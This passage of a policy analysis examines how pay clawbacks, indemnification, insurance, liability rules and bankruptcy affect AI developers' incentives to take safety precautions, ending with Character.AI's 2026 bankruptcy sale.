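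In a Bank of England experiment reported in *How Do Bonus Cap and Clawback Affect Risk and Effort Choice?* (2018), Qun Harris, Analise Mercieca and colleagues had participants choose between investments under different bonus rules. Participants took less risk when a bad result could cancel their bonus, but this effect was weaker when they had to hit a performance target to earn one. An AI executive who earns shares when the company reaches a target valuation is in much the same position as the participants with a target, though with far more at stake.

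Companies that adopted policies for recovering executives' pay before the American rule made them compulsory relied less on accounting judgments to flatter their profits. But Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen and colleagues (2015) found that managers at these companies flattered profits through real business decisions instead, as managers did after Sarbanes-Oxley. The compulsory rule has applied only since late 2023, which is too recent for much evidence on risk-taking. British regulators evidently think long deferral of pay has drawbacks too, since in October 2025 they cut the minimum period for the most senior bankers to four years.

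### What AI developers pay their leaders for

No leading AI developer appears to have announced that its chief executive would lose shares over a breach of its safety rules. Anthropic's recent awards to its leaders vest if the leaders stay and the company's registration for a stock-market listing takes effect, NDTV Profit reports. Dario Amodei's unvested stock units were worth about $30.3 million at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has promised Elon Musk shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*.

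Sam Altman had a salary of $76,000 and no equity in OpenAI in February 2026, according to Fore. Losing a year's salary would cost him less than the British regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer. A pay clause would therefore have almost no effect on him, although losing control of the company might matter to him a lot.

Microsoft, which develops its own models and backs OpenAI, has come closest to tying executives' pay to AI safety. After hackers used flaws in its systems to read American officials' email, it made cybersecurity a factor in senior executives' bonuses. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year, and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79 million, because most of it came from shares. The bonus rule also covers only the security of Microsoft's products,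 and an AI test could go wrong in other ways.

OpenAI's contracts have put employees' shares at risk, though not to enforce safety obligations. Until 2024, departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company could lose vested shares. The Hindu's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* reports that Altman said the company had never used the provision and was removing it.

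Anthropic may be better placed than most to apply a safety condition fairly. Vas Narasimhan, whom its Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed, chairs the committee that sets executives' pay. He is also one of two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so he could learn of a breach and act on it. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the listing, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) generally leaves the choice of most directors to the Trust. The threat of losing shares might deter the founders less than the size of their holdings suggests, because they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Cancelling $200 million of a founder's shares would take $160 million from charities and $40 million from the founder, though the founder may care about both losses.

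### Who ends up paying

Delaware law lets a company undo much of what a regulator or plaintiff achieves against an executive. If the regulator fines the example chief executive $10 million for starting the test, the developer can reimburse the fine, but only if the chief executive acted in good faith. In a criminal case, the chief executive must also have had no reasonable cause to believe that the conduct was unlawful. That would be hard to argue after the warning in May.

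Under the Delaware Code, the directors who are not parties to the case can decide whether the executive acted in good faith, as can a committee of them, an independent lawyer or the shareholders. The developer's only shareholder is its parent company, whose board had kept the release date. A conviction or settlement does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith. But AIG's *Legal and Practical Limits on Indemnification and Advancement in Delaware Corporate Entities*, an insurer's guide, points out that the company cannot reimburse someone a court has found acted in bad faith.

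The developer can pay an executive's legal costs as the case proceeds. A current executive only has to promise to repay the money if it turns out that the company had no right to cover it. In general, repayment is due only after a court's final decision, according to Financier Worldwide's *Director & officer indemnification and advancement provisions under Delaware law* (2021). An executive who wins has a right to reimbursement. These rules are fair to innocent executives, but they also let a guilty one fight for years with the company's money.

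An outsider who wants to limit reimbursement has to do so before anything goes wrong. If the developer's charter or bylaws give executives a right to reimbursement, the developer cannot normally take that right away after the test. The department could ask for a narrower bylaw as a condition of the sale. In California, that bylaw might conflict with another law, which requires employers to cover employees' necessary losses from doing their jobs and voids any agreement to waive that protection. That law does not protect employees who followed an order they believed was unlawful.

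If shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company can reimburse legal costs but not the damages, because those are owed to the company itself. Insurance covers the damages instead, as it did in the Boeing and Meta settlements. Directors' and officers' policies have three parts, called Sides A, B and C. Side A pays individuals directly when the company cannot or will not reimburse them. Blank Rome's *Del. Passes Legislation Approving Use of Captive Insurance for Non-Indemnifiable D&O Loss* explains that Side B repays the company when it does reimburse them, and Side C covers claims against the company itself.

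Delaware even lets a company insure its directors through an insurer it owns (a captive). Such a policy must exclude deliberate crimes, fraud and knowing violations of law, but only once a court has established them in a final judgment. Ordinary policies often contain a similar condition. This gives both sides a reason to settle before trial, because a judgment against the executive could prevent the plaintiff from collecting the insurance money.

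*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases over 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid any of their own money. Most of these cases involved too little insurance or an insolvent company. Plaintiffs can also insist on personal payments. New York State's pension fund did so after the fraud at WorldCom, and former directors paid about $25 million themselves.

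### When insurers refuse

New insurance exclusions for AI could leave more directors exposed. Berkley, an American insurer, has written one for directors' and officers' policies that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. For an AI developer, that would rule out almost every claim. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, by two lawyers for policyholders and an insurance broker (Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh), describes such exclusions as not yet standard and fairly easy to avoid. But National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that they will spread from companies' general liability policies, for which Jones Day (2026) reports a new optional industry form.

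An insurance exclusion would matter most in a shareholders' suit or after the developer had run out of money, because in other cases the company could still reimburse a director who had acted in good faith. It might make directors more careful, but it would also leave less money for anyone who sued them, and some good candidates would refuse to serve.

Insurers can also refuse cover more selectively. They now ask AI companies how they test and supervise their models, and Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) warns that an insurer may treat the answers as warranties and deny a claim if they were wrong. If the developer falsely told its insurer that an expert checked every high-risk test, its directors could lose their cover. The insurer, unlike the board, would save money by enforcing the promise.

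### Laws that forbid reimbursement

Some laws ensure that the individual pays. American companies may not pay, directly or indirectly, a fine imposed on an officer under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which punishes bribery of foreign officials. The securities rule on recovering bonuses forbids companies to compensate executives for the loss or to pay for insurance against it. American banks generally cannot reimburse penalties that federal banking regulators impose on their managers. New South Wales has banned insurance against workplace-safety fines since 2020.

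One such law, in California's insurance code, bars policies from covering fines, penalties or restitution in cases that the attorney general brings under the Unfair Competition Law. If Bonta added an executive as a defendant in the state's case against OpenAI and won, no insurer could pay the executive's penalty. The ban applies to insurers, however, so OpenAI might still be able to pay it.

Even a complete ban is hard to police, because a board can award a larger bonus the following year without giving the real reason. A regulator could ask to approve the executive's pay for a few years after the fine, but few AI developers would volunteer for that.

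### What the threat is worth

Suppose a major release would raise the example group's share price by 10%, adding $40 million to the chief executive's $400 million holding. Suppose also that releasing the model on time means breaking the safety rule, and that the chief executive sees a 25% chance of a penalty.

| Penalty | Expected cost to the chief executive | What remains of the $40 million gain |
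|---|---|---|
| $10 million fine, paid personally | $2.5 million | $37.5 million |
| $10 million fine, reimbursed | Nothing | $40 million |
| $200 million of shares cancelled | $50 million | Nothing, and a loss of $10 million |

The fine would have to reach $160 million for its expected cost to match the gain. Cancelling $200 million of shares is barely enough. If the chief executive put the chance of a penalty at 10% instead of 25%, the expected cost would fall to $20 million and the release would again be profitable. Few people calculate this precisely, and many executives care about their reputation and about not hurting anyone, but the table shows why a fine in the low millions is unlikely to worry someone whose wealth is in shares.

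It also assumes that the shares keep their value. If the model causes a disaster and the share price falls by 90%, shares that were worth $200 million are worth $20 million when the company cancels them. At a 25% chance of cancellation, the expected cost of the clause drops from $50 million to $5 million.

The chief executive would lose $360 million in the collapse anyway, which is a strong deterrent if a collapse is likely. But if the chance of one is 5%, the expected loss on the shares is $18 million, and the clause adds only $1 million. The chief executive also has a 95% chance of gaining $40 million, an expected gain of $38 million. If the disaster would do $20 billion of damage to other people, their expected loss is $1 billion.

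Cash in an account outside the group would keep its value. A $200 million cash bond with a 5% chance of being forfeited would add $10 million to the expected cost, which is still not enough. The bond would have to be $400 million, as much as the entire shareholding, and hardly anyone could or would post it.

The clause works better if it penalizes the unapproved test, whether or not a disaster follows. If an auditor reading the test logs would catch such a test half the time, an executive who could have $100 million of shares cancelled faces an expected loss of $50 million. The shares would probably still be worth close to their full price when cancelled, because the agent would not have escaped.

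## What if the harm is larger than the developer can pay for?

A clause that cancels an executive's shares is a much weaker penalty in a disaster, because the shares may already be worthless. Damages are similarly limited, because a developer that owns $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion in court, whether its model does $5 billion of damage or $200 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award.

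The economist Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000. People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause therefore take up dangerous activities too readily, and take too little care once they have. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety.

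In the model, x is what a company spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Society does best when x + p(x) × h is as small as possible. A company whose assets y are smaller than h minimizes x + p(x) × y instead, so it spends too little on care.

### A precaution nobody buys

Suppose the example developer could run its high-risk tests on a separate, permanently guarded network. Doing so would cost $1.5 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a $200 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $4 billion to $2 billion a year, so the precaution would save society more than it costs.

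The developer would save much less, because it has only $5 billion to lose. Lowering the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth $50 million a year. If victims could reach the parent's assets through one of the legal routes, the group would have $60 billion to lose and would save $600 million a year. Neither the developer nor the group would buy the precaution, because the saving would cover its cost only if the group had at least $150 billion to lose.

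The group has even less incentive to take precautions that limit the damage. An automatic shutdown that halved the harm to $100 billion would save it nothing, because it would lose all its assets either way. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) found in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* that the effects of being judgment-proof depend on whether a company can reduce the chance of an accident, the harm it causes, or both.

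A real developer may have more to lose than its net assets. If investors valued the example group at $160 billion because they expected large profits, and the accident would destroy all of that value, the precaution would save shareholders an expected $1.6 billion a year, just enough to justify it. Customers might also leave the developer after a much smaller accident. The chief executive's shares don't add much incentive, and the threat of prison might matter more. With about 0.7% of the group, the chief executive would bear roughly $10 million a year of the precaution's cost and save $4 million a year in expected losses on the $400 million holding.

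A ruinous accident can also make a developer less careful afterwards. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation), Ramakrishnan warns that such a developer may "gamble for resurrection". For a developer that owns $5 billion and expects to owe $20 billion, even a reckless release with a small chance of earning $30 billion is attractive, because a second accident would cost the owners nothing more.

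### Strict liability or negligence

Shavell found that a company unable to pay for all the harm it might cause has a stronger incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. This is because proper care removes the company's liability under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely.

A court that weighs costs against benefits should treat building the guarded network as reasonable care. A developer that doesn't build it then faces the full 2% chance of losing everything, while one that does owes nothing even if an accident happens.

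| | Assets at stake | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | $5 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| Developer and parent | $60 billion | $600 million | $1.2 billion |

Under a negligence rule, the saving doubles but still falls short of $1.5 billion. Negligence would be enough for a group with more than $75 billion at stake, half of what strict liability requires. But victims of a careful developer would receive nothing.

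Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly for this reason. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer way, but under negligence that choice improves its chances with a jury. Company lawyers could also tell managers that good testing might save the business, which they could not say under strict liability.

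But the incentive may sometimes be too weak, even on his own figures. In a second example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programs. A $10 million program cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, a $50 million program cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million program cuts it to 0.1%. He argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two more expensive programs. If courts required the $50 million program, the developer would adopt it, because the cheapest one would cost $60 million including expected liability. But if courts required the $200 million program, the developer would do better to buy the $10 million one and risk bankruptcy. A stricter standard could therefore lead to less care, unless regulators or prosecutors also enforced it.

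Economists disagree about the theory too. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* accepts Shavell's result when care takes only effort, but finds that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains one way money matters. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway, so spending it on care is partly free. He adds that this effect is small when accidents are unlikely. At a 1% chance of an accident, it makes the guarded network about $15 million cheaper. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, find that negligence can be better, worse or no different for society, so the theory does not settle which rule would suit AI.

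### Making an insurer care

Compulsory insurance gives a second company, the insurer, a financial reason to prevent accidents. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage, and so expects to pay only $1,000. If the law makes that person buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. An insurer that can see how careful its customers are will also charge careful ones less.

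If the example developer had to insure the whole $200 billion, a fair premium would be $4 billion a year without the guarded network and $2 billion with it. The developer would build the network, because spending $1.5 billion a year on it would save $2 billion in premiums. It would then pay a total of $3.5 billion a year. If its work is worth less than that, it should stop. But a new developer whose work is worth more might also have to stop, because it can't pay the premium before it earns anything. Shavell concludes that the best insurance requirement may well be less than the full harm.

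Insurance can also make things worse. If the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it charges them the same, and a developer with cover has less reason to be careful. Shavell finds that a law requiring a minimum amount of assets may then work better than one requiring insurance. An insurer could easily check whether a test network is connected to the internet, but would find it harder to judge whether engineers take warnings seriously.

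Insurers probably wouldn't sell $200 billion of cover. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that insurers usually insist on a cap, and that AI catastrophes have no precedent from which to calculate a premium. Cover of $10 billion would raise the example group's yearly saving only from $600 million to $700 million. The insurer's right to refuse cover might matter more than the premium, because if developers legally needed cover to run a high-risk test, an insurer that considered the containment inadequate could stop the test.

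### Charging for disasters that haven't happened

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe occurs. When a model causes harm that its developer can pay for, a court would add punitive damages for the larger, uninsurable risk that the developer took at the same time.

Suppose that each year the example group has a 20% chance of a $100 million accident as well as the 2% chance of a $200 billion one, and that the guarded network halves both chances. The group cannot pay $140 billion of the larger harm, which leaves other people with expected losses of $2.8 billion a year. Courts would have to award $14 billion in punitive damages after each small accident to charge the group for those losses. The group could pay that, and the network would then save it about $2 billion a year.

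Courts would need new law to do this, since they normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and base them on harm that has happened. A legislature could change those rules, but the Constitution would still limit the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. A $14 billion award would be 140 times the compensation.

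The plan also depends on small accidents happening first. A developer could avoid the punitive damages by preventing small accidents while leaving the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. Weil therefore proposes larger awards when the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, but a court would have to estimate how much they would have reduced it.

### Shareholders who owe more than they invested

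In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay whatever accident victims cannot collect from the company, each in proportion to their holding. Someone with 1% of the example parent's shares would owe $1.4 billion of the $140 billion shortfall, and would not owe more if other shareholders could not pay. Investors would pay less for shares in a dangerous company, so its managers would face the cost of the risk before any accident.

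The chief executive would owe about $1 billion, probably more than they own. Many other shareholders would also be unable to pay what they owed. Joseph Grundfest objected in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that investors would rearrange their holdings to avoid the liability, for instance by letting people beyond the reach of American courts hold the shares.

American banking provides some evidence on the effects of making shareholders liable for more than they invested. From 1863 until the 1930s, shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Many states applied the same rule, called double liability, to state-chartered banks. Richard Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) found that state banks under the rule took less risk than others, although the rule worked less well in periods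 of widespread distress. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), by Felipe Aldunate, Dirk Jenter and colleagues, compared similar banks in neighboring states during the Great Depression and found that the rate of distress was 29% higher among banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability.

Bank shareholders were often local people who knew the managers, unlike most investors in a listed AI group. The amount at stake would also remain too small, because if the example group's shareholders could lose another $60 billion, the guarded network would save them only $1.2 billion a year.

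Managers' personal exposure may matter more. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England bankers who married before or after new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Banks whose managers married after the laws took effect, and so had less to lose, borrowed more heavily and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s.

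### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. The proposal is based on state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor's customers. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing, model size and AI revenue.

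Suppose the example group has five equal rivals, who would owe the missing $140 billion. The guarded network would save the rivals a combined $1.4 billion a year and the group $600 million. If the rivals paid $1 billion of the cost and the group paid $500 million, everyone would gain. Friedman hopes for agreements of this kind, covering audits, minimum practices and shared safety tools. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, he also suggests that developers could insure one another, as many large American law firms do even though they compete for clients.

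Free-riding could prevent such a deal. The network saves each rival $280 million a year whether or not that rival helps pay for it, so each would rather leave the payment to the others. The group will pay at most $600 million, so the rivals have to provide $900 million. That takes at least four of the five, so the deal would fail if two refused.

The opposite danger is that developers who meet to discuss safety could also collude to keep prices high or adopt standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but he would allow an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Limiting the exemption to agreements a regulator has approved would make it harder to abuse.

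Another weakness of Friedman's formula is that it measures a developer's size more than its care. A developer that built the guarded network might still owe the same share of the cost of a rival's accident. Friedman does address the worry that developers will be reckless at their rivals' expense, by normally requiring the developer responsible for an accident to use up its own money first, with possible exceptions if its collapse would itself be dangerous.

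American nuclear power has a version of this system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, which supports Friedman's prediction that shared liability leads to monitoring. But nuclear operators mostly serve different regions and have few secrets from one another, while AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival inspect their test environments.

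### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states to adopt. It would make developers of the largest models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. If several developers contributed to the model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them.

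The bill would not require insurance and might even obstruct it. It voids contracts that require anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer, and an ordinary liability policy requires the insurer to do that. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, presents the clause as protection for smaller businesses. A court might well read it that way, but an explicit exception for insurers would remove any doubt about whether the clause applies to them.

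The summary describes harms that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", yet it relies on liability to make developers careful. Liability should do that for an accident just above the $1 billion threshold, which the example developer could pay for in full. If the harm were $200 billion, the developer could lose at most $5 billion, or 2.5% of the harm.

A parent company would be liable only if it controlled the developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. The example parent could set the developer's budget and ration its chips, and still avoid liability by leaving decisions about tests to the developer, much as it could under *Bestfoods*.

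The bill's effect on individuals is less clear. It exempts board members who lack day-to-day authority, which suggests that a chief executive with that authority could be liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, defines a "person" to include individuals, but the catastrophic-harm bill leaves the word undefined. The chief executive in the example might therefore owe $200 billion. The Institute may not have intended this, since its summary describes the liable developers as companies.

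Illinois legislators have instead considered limiting developers' liability. Under a bill that OpenAI supported, a developer could avoid liability for critical harms if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was merely careless might then pay nothing, even if it could afford to pay.

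### Directors who can't pay either

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent experts to investigate its risks, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used.

No director could pay $200 billion, but personal liability could still work because directors can spend the company's money to protect their own. Suppose a rival has already built a guarded network, and each of the example developer's nine directors has $50 million outside the group. If the developer doesn't build one, each director faces a 2% yearly chance of losing that money, an expected loss of $1 million a year. Building the network would remove that risk, and shareholders would bear almost all of the $1.5 billion cost.

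The same incentive could make directors so cautious that they reject useful work. The parent could also weaken the incentive by appointing directors who own very little or, unless the law forbade it, by promising to cover their losses.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change in liability would be enough, and wants officials or independent experts to have the power to check developers' precautions in advance. A law requiring the guarded network could work no matter how little the developer owned, as long as an inspector could stop the tests.

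## What if the developer's assets cannot be separated?

An inspector can stop a test even if the developer owns very little, but a victim who wants damages needs assets to collect from. A developer's assets may be out of reach because they are mixed with those of a larger group, are worth little separately, or would spread the danger if sold. Different mechanisms fail in each case, so a fix for one may not help with another.

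### What separate assets do for creditors

Limited liability keeps a company's creditors from taking its owners' other property. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that it matters more to protect the company's assets from the owners' creditors, who cannot take them until the company has paid its own debts. Hansmann and Kraakman called this protection affirmative asset partitioning, because it sets aside a pool of assets for the people who deal with the company.

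A company could get much of limited liability by asking each lender to accept it in a contract. Affirmative partitioning would be almost impossible to create that way, because every owner would need a waiver from everyone they owed money to, and the company's lenders would have to trust that no owner had missed anyone.

Suppose losses in another business leave the example parent with $100 billion in debts and $60 billion in assets outside the developer. The developer still has its $5 billion and owes accident victims $4 billion. Because the developer's assets are separate, the victims collect in full and the parent's creditors get the remaining $1 billion. If the group were a single company, its $65 billion in assets would have to cover $104 billion in claims, and the victims would receive $2.5 billion.

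This protection helps victims only when the parent is in trouble, and only if the developer really holds the assets in its accounts and somebody can turn them into cash.

### A developer mixed into a larger group

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years trying to regain some legal independence. Its founders thought no single corporation should control powerful AI, and one of their ideas was to adopt a legal structure that nonprofits use, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2021. Google refused, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

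DeepMind was already a separate British company with its own accounts, so a nonprofit could in principle have held its shares. But its revenue came from the rest of Google's group, and in 2019 the group wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The nonprofit would have needed Google's money and computers immediately after taking over.

Meta's AI laboratory is part of the company that runs Facebook and Instagram, so it has no shares or directors of its own for a trust to hold or choose. A parent guarantee would add nothing, because Meta already bears any liability arising from the laboratory's work. Victims may be better off, though, since they can collect from all of Meta's assets without asking a court to pierce the corporate veil.

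xAI lies somewhere between the two. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Reuters reported at the time that xAI would become a subsidiary, which would keep its debts from automatically becoming SpaceX's. A subsidiary has shares that a trust could hold, but Musk controls both companies, and the parent can reorganize the subsidiary or absorb it. A regulator might also hesitate to threaten the group as a whole, because NASA and the Pentagon rely on its rockets.

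Mixing the developer's assets with its parent's therefore mainly disables mechanisms that attach to a particular company, such as special shares in the developer. If the example parent dissolved the developer and hired its staff directly, a trust holding such shares would have nothing to control. A promise by the parent about the model would survive the reorganization. The holder of that promise could go to court over an early test, but could not choose who makes the next decision.

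The parent's directors must also consider shareholders who may have invested in the company for its rockets or advertising. Delaware courts let directors spend money on safety if it could plausibly benefit the company, for instance by attracting engineers or cautious customers. They are less tolerant of directors who say that shareholders' returns do not matter. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted to preserve the site's public-service culture. The example parent's board could probably justify giving an expert a veto over high-risk tests, but it would have much more trouble justifying a gift of the whole developer to a trust.

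Since 2024, Delaware has expressly allowed companies to give current or prospective shareholders contractual vetoes over the board's decisions. The provision does not mention outsiders who own no shares, so a safety trust's veto would be more legally secure if the trust owned at least one share.

### Assets that are worth little apart

Even a developer with its own balance sheet may own little that victims could seize and sell, because AI developers rent much of their computing power. In January 2026, the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for a $5.4 billion purchase of chips and other equipment. A company called Valor Compute Infrastructure would own the equipment and lease it to xAI, so plaintiffs who won a lawsuit against xAI could not seize it.

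When a developer or its supplier borrows to buy chips, the lender usually takes the chips as collateral and has first claim on the proceeds if they are sold. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, borrowed $2.6 billion in July 2025 to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. Investors in large projects can also get a guarantee from a wealthy customer. When Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital agreed to build a $27 billion data center in Louisiana, Meta guaranteed part of the site's value for its first 16 years. People harmed by a model trained there will not have had the chance to negotiate for such protection, as the investors did.

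Suppose the example developer's accounts show $5 billion in chips, $4 billion in model weights and a $4 billion loan secured on the chips, for net assets of $5 billion. After a disaster, the chips sell for $3 billion, and the lender takes all the proceeds. If nobody can safely buy the weights, the victims get nothing.

Long-term computing contracts can shrink the victims' share further. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft over several years. If a bankrupt developer cancels such a contract, the supplier can claim its losses alongside the victims. If the developer has $5 billion in cash and owes victims $20 billion, a $30 billion claim from the supplier would cut the victims' recovery from $5 billion to $2 billion.

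A lender can take model weights as collateral, but would find them hard to sell. Bidders want to test a model before they pay for it, but a bidder who obtains a copy no longer needs to buy it. The price also falls whenever a competitor releases a better model. The buyer's legal rights are unclear because copyright protects human authorship, and a training process sets the weights. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that AI assets without intellectual-property protection may have limited value in a sale, and calls this area of law largely uncharted.

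These problems weaken every mechanism that depends on collecting money from the developer, including damages, fines and Shavell's minimum asset requirement. A regulator that counted the model weights at their book value might approve a developer that could not pay any damages or fines.

### What Character.AI had left to sell

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to AI characters. Its operator, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. Families had alleged that its chatbots contributed to the suicides of two children, and several states were investigating or suing the company. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. It spent $56.1 million on computing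 from January to August, while its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million (Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*).

Character.AI had already lost much of its value. Google hired its two founders in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reported that by August 2025 the company had largely moved from its own models to open ones such as Meta's Llama. Disney then hired 66 of the remaining 86 employees. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the $20 million it offered for a license to the technology.

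The $180 million is pay for future work, so Disney would not otherwise have paid it to creditors. But the figures suggest that the technology was worth much less than the people who understood it. Bankruptcy law allows the recovery of property that a failing company transferred for too little, but employees aren't property, and California generally refuses to enforce agreements that would stop them from joining another company. Weiss observes that large technology companies often invest in AI startups more for early access to technology and talent than for financial returns. A company with that aim can get the technology and talent without taking on the startup's liabilities.

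Disney insisted on completing its deal through the bankruptcy court. Mathur's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* describes the arrangement as an attempt to separate the technology and staff from the company's legal risks. A bankruptcy court can approve a sale "free and clear", meaning the buyer takes the assets and the old creditors must seek payment from the sale money. Such a sale can therefore defeat the kind of successor clause that the government department wanted from the example developer.

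The remaining assets included the brand, the app, the AI models and the users' private conversations. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users had discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists. The data also included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

### What the states asked for, and what the court decided

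Two days after the filing, attorneys general for 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that they expected any buyer to meet nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). These included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as doctors or lawyers, and a ban on using chats to train models beyond what users had agreed to.

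The states also objected to the auction rules, as did the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog. They argued that Disney's hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on October 30 that he would overrule the objections, and he approved the rules on November 4. He let Disney keep a $700,000 fee if another bidder displaced it, so a rival for the license had to offer at least $21.7 million.

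The states had more success with privacy. If a sale of personal data would break the company's own privacy policy, bankruptcy law generally requires an independent ombudsman to examine the sale before the court can approve it. Character.AI's policy said that it did not sell personal information for money, but also that it might disclose data in a sale of the company. The judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman on November 17. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that he chose the narrower role the company had proposed over the broader one the states wanted. The ombudsman advises the judge and cannot block a sale.

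Smirks and Pangs Acquisition was formed on November 13 and became the opening bidder for the app the next day, without naming its investors. The judge accepted the company as opening bidder on November 24, after it had disclosed that the investment firm Octave was behind it. By then, 42 attorneys general were asking him to reject the sale, or at least to exclude children's conversations and impose enforceable safeguards. Constantin reports that they complained the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data.

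Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, or $32 million with its other terms, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney won the license for $20 million. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. But Character.ai can exclude only users it knows are under 18, and some children may have registered as adults. As of December 2, the judge had not approved either sale, and a hearing was due on December 7 and 8.

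The states' conditions would protect users, but conditions tend to lower the price bidders will pay, which leaves less money for the families already harmed. An attorney general who objects to a dangerous sale may therefore reduce what victims receive, even if the objection is right.

### How injury claims rank

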